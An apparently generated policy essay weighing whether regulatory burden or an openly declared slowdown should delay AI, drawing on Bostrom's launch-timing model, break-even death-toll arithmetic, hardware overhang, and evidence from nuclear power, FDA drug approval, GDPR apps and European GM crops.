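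Plan A's boldest proposal for dealing with secrecy is "total research transparency", under which companies would publish their training code and algorithms but keep the finished models secure. Regulators in each country could then see what the other country was allowing, and independent scientists could check both. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the hope in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The drawback is that secret projects could use the published methods. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that 38% of progress would leak to them in usable form, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. It also estimates that the wider world would have 90% of the information that matters for decisions about safety, weighted by importance, compared with almost none under the strictest secrecy.

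Transparency does not settle what to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that, in the scenario, a training practice is banned if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A powerful country could therefore press for a ban on whatever threatened its interests, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that each restriction should be tied to a danger. Someone replying on behalf of the plan's authors invited better ideas and argued that even case-by-case bargaining would be a significant improvement on the present. A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised a similar worry that whoever controls the limit on capability could keep AI scarce for profit.

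A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan is too permissive, because researchers who can publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries. One author replied that penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers, but was open to them if the political will appeared and the harms could be limited. The author also conceded that a long halt to AI progress, which the scenario calls Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

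An open rule with a stated trigger can win over people who doubt the danger. Another Astral Codex Ten reader, who expects no sudden leap to superintelligence, promised to support some level of international agreement if AI raised annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or created a proven threat far beyond today's, such as a biological weapon that an AI had developed in a laboratory. Lowenstein's plan offers such a person nothing. But these signs might come too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so.

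### Requests from inside the industry

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for less than Plan A. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

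AI that does AI research is one danger that could justify such a pace. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* warns that if companies automate this work, AI might make jumps as large as the one in hacking skill that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model every week or even every day. People would also have less oversight of the work. An evaluator inside a company could notice this sooner than a regulator who saw only the finished model.

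The response weakens one of Lowenstein's reasons for preferring regulatory burden, since the heads of two leading companies have now publicly accepted the aim of pacing AI. But the only firm promises they have made concern evaluators. Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but their report won't slow AI unless someone has agreed to act on it.

### When the better law is not on offer

Supporters of regulatory burden can reply that holding out for a well-designed rule won't slow AI if the rule never passes. Plan A simply stipulates that America makes only good decisions. A treaty needs two rivals to agree, and a safety-case law needs a legislature willing to let officials stop a very profitable industry.

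Legal scholars have had much the same argument about ordinary safety rules. Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, asked why writers who wanted laws against AI catastrophes kept opposing the ones legislators proposed. His main example was New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had just passed. The bill would require developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. If they failed, the state's attorney general could sue them for $10 million to $30 million.

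Kevin Frazier had objected that the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general lacked resources, that words such as "appropriate" were vague, and that there might be too few auditors. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had made similar criticisms of SB 1047, an earlier California bill. All three preferred a single federal law. Salib thought most of the criticisms were fair but would apply to almost any law. In his view, critics should reject an imperfect bill in favour of a better one only if they can say what the better one would contain and have reason to think Congress will offer it.

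He saw no sign that Congress would act on AI safety. The Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, and a proposed ban on state AI laws would have lasted ten years, long enough for AI to transform the world. He also thought the average AI bill was so bad that a future federal law would probably be worse than RAISE. He was not worried about fifty conflicting state laws, because the first such law would have nothing to conflict with and other states could copy it.

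Later events partly support him. New York has finalised the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* described it, along with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, as "harmonized approaches". OpenAI proposed writing these laws into federal law and then pre-empting the states, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. An imperfect state law can therefore become a model for a national one, although OpenAI's plan is only a proposal.

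People who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence can accept Salib's conclusion and still expect little from such laws. Safety reports and protection for whistleblowers might reveal alarming behaviour, and monitoring would help a government enforce stricter rules later. But a weak law might persuade legislators that they had done enough. Psychologists have tested whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a large one, with mixed results. It makes sense for supporters of a ban to endorse a weak bill when doing so has no downside for them, and to put most of their effort into stronger ones.

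Salib's argument is less useful to supporters of burden. He is sceptical of AI regulation in general and praises RAISE partly because it is light. Under it, companies choose their own precautions, private citizens cannot sue, and the penalties are unlikely to be ruinous. A vaguely worded safety law may still prevent a disaster, whereas Lowenstein's forms could do so only by causing delay.

The Plan A co-author guesses that even a crude slowdown, in this case a ten-year limit on computing power that governments actually enforce, would do much better than none. This is better support for regulatory burden, because someone who accepts the guess and thinks a careful slowdown will never pass should want the crude one. But a supporter of burden would have to show that paperwork and lawsuits in one country could achieve anything like that limit.

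## The case against delaying AI through regulation

Some opponents of Lowenstein's agency would also oppose a careful, openly declared slowdown. They think humanity loses by waiting, or that no real government would use the time well. They point to the people who will die before AI can cure them, armies' interest in any powerful technology, and the sudden jump in AI progress that may follow when a restriction ends.

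### Deaths during the delay

An AI that did medical research better than people might cure most diseases and perhaps ageing itself. If so, every death while a regulator holds it back counts against the regulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His 2014 book did much to spread the fear of misaligned AI. He now objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. He instead compares building it to a risky operation on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

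Bostrom counts only what happens to people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 more years to live on average. With a safe one, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

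(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. One critic protested that only a small and probably malevolent group would accept a deal that killed 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom answered that the figure marks the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that he had not called such a risk acceptable.

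His next model asks when to launch. People die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. The launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or today, if the formula gives zero or less. It finds the moment when a little more safety research would save fewer years of life than the deaths during the wait would cost. The table shows some of the results.

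| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people gain little by waiting. Someone who follows the formula also accepts a large risk at launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is still about 19% after the eight-month wait.

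The results depend on what people value. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best option in the table is to launch immediately. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, an immediate launch is best again. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, so a policy that prioritises the worst off would favour an earlier date.

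Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate, which makes short delays look worse than they are. In the model, 2.5% of people die in the first year, but the real figure is about 0.7%, because most people are not old. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the error matters less for delays of several decades.

In a more elaborate version of the model, the pace of safety research varies. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a working AGI to test and can use its help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20%, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI exists, then more slowly. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best plan is to pause for about nine months before releasing it. If people can hurry, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build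 AGI right away, pause for a little over a year, and still release it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

On Bostrom's assumptions, regulatory burden would tend to slow AI research too early. Forms and hearings start slowing researchers on the day the law takes effect, when a year of delay adds less safety than it would after AGI exists. Only an agency that could also hold back a finished system could impose the pause he values most.

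Bostrom does not conclude that governments should reject every delay, and he says his models imply no particular policy. But he lists ways in which a pause could backfire. In one, which closely resembles Lowenstein's agency, badly designed rules add bureaucracy and slow useful products, while box-ticking crowds out real work on safety. He also notes that taxes on data centres, or laws that make it harder to lay off workers, would slow AI even if legislators passed them for other reasons. He thinks people judging such laws should know whether that effect is desirable. Critics have still read the paper as a call for speed. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

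### What a year has to buy

A simpler calculation shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI to save as many people now alive as it loses. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that safe AI would end those deaths, and that AI built today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the world waits a year, 60 million people die who would have had an 80% chance of being saved, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 60 = 48 million lives. Each percentage point taken off the risk saves an expected 1% of 8.2 billion people, or 82 million. The delay must therefore cut the risk by 48/82, or about 0.6 percentage points.

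Carlsmith's higher threshold, described above, is close to this figure, as is the one that LessWrong users Daniel Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett discussed in the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. Barnett used the yearly death rate of 0.7% as the threshold for a one-year pause, and Kokotajlo agreed for people who care mostly about those alive today. They disagreed about how much a pause would help. Kokotajlo thought a pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points, enough to justify it even for an elderly relative with cancer. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10% and doubted the explanations people had given of how a pause would reduce it.

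The calculation depends heavily on the initial risk. If AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay loses only 6 million expected lives and needs to cut the risk by just 0.07 percentage points to make up for them. For someone as pessimistic as Lowenstein, delay therefore has almost no downside. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to cut it by about 0.7 points, nearly three-quarters of the total, and it is hard to see how one year of research could do that.

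The benefits of AI may also be smaller. If safe AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lose 4.8 million expected lives, and it would break even if it reduced the risk from AI by 0.06 percentage points. Delay would also lose fewer lives if medicine advanced quickly without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if people knew ageing would slow by 90% within five years anyway, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail.

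Counting future generations further reduces how much a delay must lower the risk to be justified. If human survival would allow ten times the present population to live later, and each of those lives counts as much as one today, a percentage point of risk is equivalent to about 900 million lives. A one-year delay would then need to lower the risk by only 0.05 points to save as many lives as are lost during it. With a much larger future population, the deaths during the delay hardly affect the answer, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares that chance with the danger from AI and concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others together.

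Many of Bostrom's readers objected that his paper leaves out future people. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, pointed out that besides extra years for themselves, people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a sensible position.

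One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With the risk starting at 20% and falling by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. Those people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, so the case for hurrying depends on almost complete indifference to anyone not yet born.

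Finally, a year's delay may not make AI any safer. In that case, the expected loss of 48 million lives would bring no benefit, however much or little future people count. This objection is stronger against regulatory burden than against a targeted slowdown, because regulation that delays every AI project also delays alignment research. If it hampered that research enough to raise the risk by one percentage point, the expected loss would grow to 130 million lives.

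### Whether a regulator who delays a cure does harm

Readers discussing Bostrom's paper also disagreed about how to describe these deaths. One wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including LessWrong's own readers and their parents, and that the community avoided facing this. Another objected to the word "harm", arguing that a patient sues the factory whose chemicals caused the cancer, not the scientist who retired a year before discovering a cure or the agency that refused to fund the research. On this view, someone who slows medical progress fails to prevent a death that the disease causes.

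The first reader answered that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head surely harms the patient, and that a government that forbids companies to develop AI is more like the gunman than the scientist who retires. The objector agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that this was because he used force, since a surgeon who walked away in the middle of an operation would harm the patient too. Patients have a claim on a surgeon who has begun to operate, but not on discoveries that a scientist has yet to make.

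The objector later conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, and maintained only that the regulator is not responsible for it. People expect a much stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to help, so the word "harm" puts an extra burden on supporters of regulation. The objector suggested calling the deaths "a cost in human lives" instead.

That suggestion fits the break-even calculation, where the 48 million count the same under either description. The description matters if delay only just breaks even. Someone who thinks the regulator does harm may demand a cut in risk well above 0.6 points, just as most people would want a doctor to save many more than one patient before sacrificing one.

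Deliberately burdening AI research with regulation looks more like the gunman's act than like refusing a grant, because the backer wants the work to stop. But the surgeon's operation endangers only the patient, while AI developers put everyone at risk. A closer comparison would be a surgeon whose operation might save one patient or blow up the hospital. If that danger was real, few people would say that stopping the surgeon wronged the patient. The dispute therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether a delay would prevent it.

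### Governments that want AI for themselves

Even if a delay is worthwhile on these figures, a government would have to impose it. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* in April 2024 that governments are poorly placed to prevent extinction. In his view, officials care about what happens within their borders and terms of office, whereas extinction is a global loss, possibly many years away.

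A reader asked Tabarrok whether he would rather trust companies, which care about profit in the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that companies take better account of the future than governments do, because the price of a business depends on what buyers expect it to earn. He argued that a farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. The reader objected that if politicians followed only their own interests, they would obey the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless.

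The farmer in Tabarrok's example takes care of his soil because he would bear most of the loss if he ruined it. An AI company that risked everyone's lives could lose only its own value, a tiny fraction of the world's loss. Tabarrok admitted that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but said the important question is whether governments would improve them.

Kokotajlo complained that the post ignored what supporters of regulation believe. He wrote that they know regulation often goes wrong, but want to try it because they expect a world without it to fare even worse. He compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. Bostrom later used the same comparison to argue for building superintelligence, but the threat he had in mind was old age and disease rather than unregulated AI.

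Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought supporters of regulation had written very little about how it might increase the danger. He believed that rules strong enough to satisfy the most pessimistic people could lead to totalitarian rule, or put AI in the hands of governments that were worse at alignment than the companies. He concluded that people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it above 80% were no longer natural allies.

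Kokotajlo answered that he had often raised the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the agency meant to regulate it, and had even called it the most likely outcome. He feared a pause that exempted the largest companies, and his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He therefore wanted specific rules rather than more AI regulation in general. At a minimum, companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. At the other extreme, he imagined moving all AGI research into a single United Nations project. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known supporters of slowing AI, thus sides with Tabarrok against Lowenstein on this point. Lowenstein's vague rules and favours to special interests would give companies many chances to steer the agency for their own benefit.

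In a 2025 essay in the magazine *Palladium*, Ben Landau-Taylor described people worried about AI as one of several factions that "seek to cripple it via weaponized regulation", and he predicted that they would fail. He argued that if they convince the American government that AI will decide the future of humanity, the government will develop AI for military use rather than regulate it to a halt. He says the government has done the same with every powerful new technology whose importance it grasped in the past hundred years.

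His history of the AI companies suggests that warnings about AGI can also promote it. People who feared AGI helped fund the companies that are trying to build it. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the organisation that became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI.

The military record is more mixed than Landau-Taylor allows. Governments that restricted civilian nuclear reactors also built thousands of warheads, which supports his argument. But the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and closed a working programme. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty against them and secretly expanded its own programme. So a government can give up a weapon it understands well, but there is no guarantee that its rival will.

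Some of Landau-Taylor's readers said that fear of military use had kept them away from governments until about 2022 or 2023, which is another explanation for the long silence about slowing AI. One wished the field had never believed in this danger, because it might then have tried something better. Others objected that he treats delay as a way to wait for wiser institutions, when most supporters want time for alignment research, which accumulates even if governments stay the same. A reader also argued that government interest could help alignment more than capabilities. By that reader's figures, the world spends about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government could multiply safety spending many times over but could hardly do the same for capabilities.

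That last argument depends on what officials choose to buy, and a defence ministry that has just learned how powerful AI could be may well prefer capabilities. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry, arguing that anyone who fears governments will do AI research badly should want a law forbidding them to do it. Such a law would have to bind the government that passed it. Bostrom considers a national security exemption one of the ways a pause could go wrong, because it would move AI work into military projects with less public oversight and perhaps less skill at alignment.

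Landau-Taylor's prediction applies most directly to an open slowdown, because its backers have to explain why AI is so powerful that the world should wait. Lowenstein's forms about jobs would give military leaders no reason to think that AI wins wars. But this advantage over an open slowdown is shrinking, since officials can learn about AI's power from the companies that sell it.

Landau-Taylor's essay is also hard to reconcile with the argument from deaths, because he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. If he is right, a few years of regulation would postpone few of Bostrom's cures, and far fewer people now alive would die because of the delay. Opponents of delay can accept both that governments would turn AI into a weapon and that AI is urgently needed for medicine, but only if they reject his view of the timing.

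### Overhang

AI progress might also be more dangerous after a delay ends, because of the overhang that worries critics of Plan A. A law that limits training runs does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving their methods, and the gains from the two multiply.

Suppose a law freezes the size of the largest training run for three years. If the computing power available to a company doubles every year, it has eight times as much at the end. If better methods also halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, each computer can then do what about 23 could do before the freeze. The first training run after the freeze could use the equivalent of about 180 times the computing power of the last one before it. Without the freeze, companies would have made the same increase gradually over the three years and released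 weaker models along the way.

An overhang can cancel much of the delay, but it does not bring AGI earlier than it would have come with no restriction, since companies only catch up with where they would have been. If they caught up completely before reaching AGI, it would arrive on the original date, and alignment researchers would have lost three years in which to study intermediate models. Bostrom adds that the public would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI systems. In the worst case, he writes, a pause would last until people could run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, which no government could control. McAleese also lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase AI risk.

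The usual reply is that this mechanism depends on chip production growing as fast as it would have without the law. Companies buy advanced chips largely because they expect to train better models and sell them. If a law prevents that, they will order fewer, and chip makers will build fewer factories. In the example, if available computing power grew by 25% a year instead of doubling, it would roughly double over the three years, and the jump at the end would shrink from 180 times to about 44. If the shortage of computers for experiments also halved the pace at which methods improved, the jump would be about nine times.

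How much demand for chips would fall depends on the restriction. A limit on training alone would leave many buyers in the market, because companies also need chips to run the models they already sell. Limiting chip production too would leave a smaller overhang, but it would deprive hospitals and other users of computing power that poses no danger.

Regulatory burden might create less of an overhang than a freeze. If paperwork slows every project, companies can still train larger models as chips arrive, though later than they wanted, and the added cost discourages some of them from buying chips. A steady burden also has no fixed end date for which companies could stockpile computers. The danger would return if the burden ended suddenly, for instance if a court struck down the agency while several companies had the chips for a much larger training run and needed only permission to start.

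## Whether regulatory burden slows a field of research

Lowenstein thought regulators were excellent at stalling growth, and many critics of regulation agree. Both cite mainly the histories of nuclear power and medicine. Economists have studied these industries for decades and usually find that regulation slowed something, but they disagree about how much. They have mostly counted products, such as reactors, medicines and apps, and a rule can hold back a product without slowing the research behind it.

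### How a rule slows research

The simplest burden is a fixed cost. Suppose a company expects a project to earn $5 million and cost $4 million. If a new rule adds $1.5 million for lawyers and paperwork, the company drops the project. The same $1.5 million hardly affects a project expected to earn $500 million, so that project goes ahead. Fixed costs therefore remove the projects with the lowest expected profit first. This is a problem for someone who wants to delay AGI, since the companies pursuing it expect it to be enormously profitable.

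Waiting costs more when the project is worth more. If a company will receive revenue *R*, and a regulator delays it by *t* years, the present value of that revenue is

*R* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ,

where *r* is the yearly return the company could earn on its money elsewhere. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, worked out from rough data that the FDA's average approval time for a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. With a return of 10%, the extra 20 months would cut the present value of $100 million in revenue to about $85 million. If the drug's patent expires on a fixed date, the company also loses 20 months of protected sales.

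For an AI company, the second kind of loss could be much larger than the first. If a model would sell well for 15 months before a better one replaced it, a five-month wait would cut its revenue by a third. But if every competitor has to wait as long, the better model also arrives late, and the first stays in demand longer.

Companies also have to consider that the regulator may reject a drug. In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market. By the mid-1970s, fewer than one in ten did, according to estimates that Grabowski and colleagues cite. Companies went from paying for about three sets of trials per successful drug to paying for more than ten. Stricter regulation was only one possible reason for the lower success rate.

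Uncertainty about the law can discourage people even when nothing forbids their work. Mechanised sawmills reportedly came late to England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Vague wording, which Lowenstein wanted, could similarly discourage cautious investors, though bolder ones might go ahead and let a court decide.

Liability gives companies an expected cost rather than a wait for approval. A company that sees a 1% chance of paying $1 billion in damages has an expected cost of $10 million, which it can reduce by taking precautions or buying insurance. Most claims will come from customers and other people harmed by released systems, so liability would mostly slow releases. It would also slow research if slower releases left companies with less revenue to spend on it, or if precautions took up their researchers' time.

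### Nuclear power

Critics of nuclear regulation often blame the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. A plant that already meets the legal limit must reduce exposure further if it reasonably can. Officials are supposed to take cost into account, but critics argue that this makes matters worse, because if engineers find a cheaper way to build reactors, the owner can afford more shielding and the regulator can then call it reasonable. They conclude that nuclear power can never become much cheaper than its competitors. A rule like that would suit Lowenstein's purpose, because the burden would grow as the technology improved.

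American nuclear power fell short of expectations. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated the industry, projected that reactors would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. They supplied about a fifth. Plants started after 1970 cost on average 241% more than planned, excluding interest.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tried to find out why nuclear plants became more expensive to build. They first studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose within all four of the standard designs they examined, although engineers usually expect later copies of a design to be cheaper.

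They then broke down the cost of one common design into 61 parts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. The government database that supplied the figures lists several causes, including the spread of safety rules, redesigns in response to them, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale among workers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites the 72% in an overview of nuclear costs and reports that most observers blame growing regulation for the rise in labour costs.

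The closest thing to a measurement of regulation's share of rising reactor costs covers only the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on the site, and another 30% or so to research and development, including a new design with much thicker steel. The rest came from falling productivity that no regulation directly required. Interviews with workers from the period found that they were idle or unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because tools and materials had not arrived or several crews were trying to work in the same space.

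The 30% doesn't measure the cost of ALARA or the full cost of safety. The new containment design was partly meant to keep the reactor cool in an emergency without help from its operators, and regulation may have indirectly caused some of the lost productivity. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost in the 1970s and 1980s. The study supports the claim that regulation substantially raised costs, but not that regulation alone ruined the industry.

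*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many of these countries than in the United States, and in some periods they fell. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, in which Nordhaus presents the results, attributes the steep American increase to construction delays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. If reactors do not inevitably become more expensive, something about American policy, management or construction probably caused the increase there.

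Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse the study of selecting its data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object that it uses overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built in one night. For a company that borrows at 7% and spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period, interest adds about $1 billion if the work takes five years and more than $2 billion if it takes ten. The overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases, so a comparison of overnight costs misses a large part of the expense a slow regulator can add.

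Higher construction costs seem to have affected research as well, since companies have little reason to develop new reactors if no utility will buy them. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran in the 1960s, and China's newer pebble-bed plant is based on a German reactor of the same era. But governments also lost interest in paying for reactor research, and cheap natural gas later made new plants harder to sell, so regulation can be only part of the cause.

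### Medicines

The FDA is a better test of Lowenstein's plan because it was his model and it controls research as well as sales. Before 1962, a company had to show that a drug was safe, and the agency had a limited time to object. Congress amended the law that year, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe. The amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline, and gave the agency control over tests on people.

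Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 drug amendments, he modeled how companies respond to the size of the market. He assumed that they wanted more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors rose, and that each year they closed part of the gap between the number they wanted and the number they had. He fitted this model to the years 1948–62, and it predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the period that followed. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments, and estimated that they harmed consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would.

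His model fitted the earlier years well, but it was based on only 15 observations. Grabowski and colleagues criticised him for blaming regulation for everything the model failed to predict. Researchers might have already found the easier drugs, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required, and advances in toxicology might have led companies to run more tests voluntarily. One economist they quote argued that fewer adventurous drugs would have entered trials even if the FDA had done nothing.

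To separate these explanations, they compared the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties, and thalidomide had harmed British families, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced for a given amount of research spending, with 1966–70 set at 100.

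| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Drug research productivity fell to about a sixth of its original level in the United States and about a third in Britain, so a large part of the American decline would probably have happened anyway. Using the British trend to allow for other causes, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of each new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. After 1970 productivity fell faster in Britain, which had just tightened its own rules.

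The comparison has weaknesses. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA too. Both would make the estimate too low, since regulation would have caused some of the British decline as well. On the other hand, the method assumes that without the amendments American productivity would have declined at the British rate, and only two of the British observations are from before 1962.

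Grabowski and colleagues found little support for the FDA's first defence, that the missing drugs were mostly useless. Most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline, and new drugs' share of the market fell from 20% in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71. The FDA seems to have held back good drugs along with bad ones, much as Lowenstein would have predicted.

But spending on drug research rose severalfold over the same period. Companies kept researching and got less for their money, which is a problem for anyone hoping to slow AI the same way. Suppose a rule doubles what an AI company must spend to get a given result, roughly the effect that the British comparison suggests for drugs. If the company's research budget also doubles every year, it reaches each result about a year late, and the delay stays at about a year unless the burden keeps growing. To keep slowing a rapidly growing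 field, a rule must take an ever larger share of its resources or impose a limit that more spending cannot overcome.

### Apps, French companies and European crops

Software is closer to AI, and economists could study how regulation affects it after Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. The law required app developers to protect people's data and get consent for many uses of it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever was larger.

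*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which developers introduced new ones fell by 47.2%. The paper explains the fall in new apps with a simple model, in which developers create an app if they expect it to earn more than it costs to develop. GDPR raised costs and lowered expected revenue, so developers created fewer apps.

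Developers cannot easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the apps they gave up included some that people would have wanted. The NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. If AI researchers are equally bad at predicting which experiments will lead to a breakthrough, a burden that discourages experiments would also prevent breakthroughs.

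The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers. As challenges of complying, 85% named administrative burdens and 36% named not knowing enough about the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Since the survey reached only developers who were still in business, it may understate the damage.

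The study's main weakness is that it lacks a comparison group. The law covered any company that handled Europeans' data, wherever it was based, and Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to find apps the law did not affect. Anything else that changed at about the same time, such as the store's own policies, could therefore explain part of the fall. Their paper had also not yet gone through peer review. Even if the numbers are right, a small developer who abandons an app because of a few weeks of legal work is a poor guide to what a company that has already spent billions of dollars on training models would do.

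The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied patents, which are closer to research. In France, many labour regulations apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. The economists found that companies just below this threshold were noticeably less likely to patent anything, apparently because an invention that made them grow would bring new obligations. When demand for their products rose, these companies' inventing also increased less than that of other companies. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the regulations reduced innovation by about 5%.

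Most of the loss was in minor improvements. A company that would face a large new burden if it grew at all has little reason to pursue a small gain, but it may still try for a very large one. If AI companies behave the same way, burdensome regulation would discourage many modest projects and have the least effect on attempts to build AGI. But the analogy is loose, because the French burden starts at a certain size and the leading AI companies are far above any such threshold.

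Genetically modified crops in Europe are probably the strongest example of regulatory burden almost stopping an industry. The EU approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and approval remained slow and politically difficult afterwards. European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. Europe still imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed. The rules did much to keep the crops out of European fields but much less to stop other countries from developing them.

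### Burdens that people evade or remove

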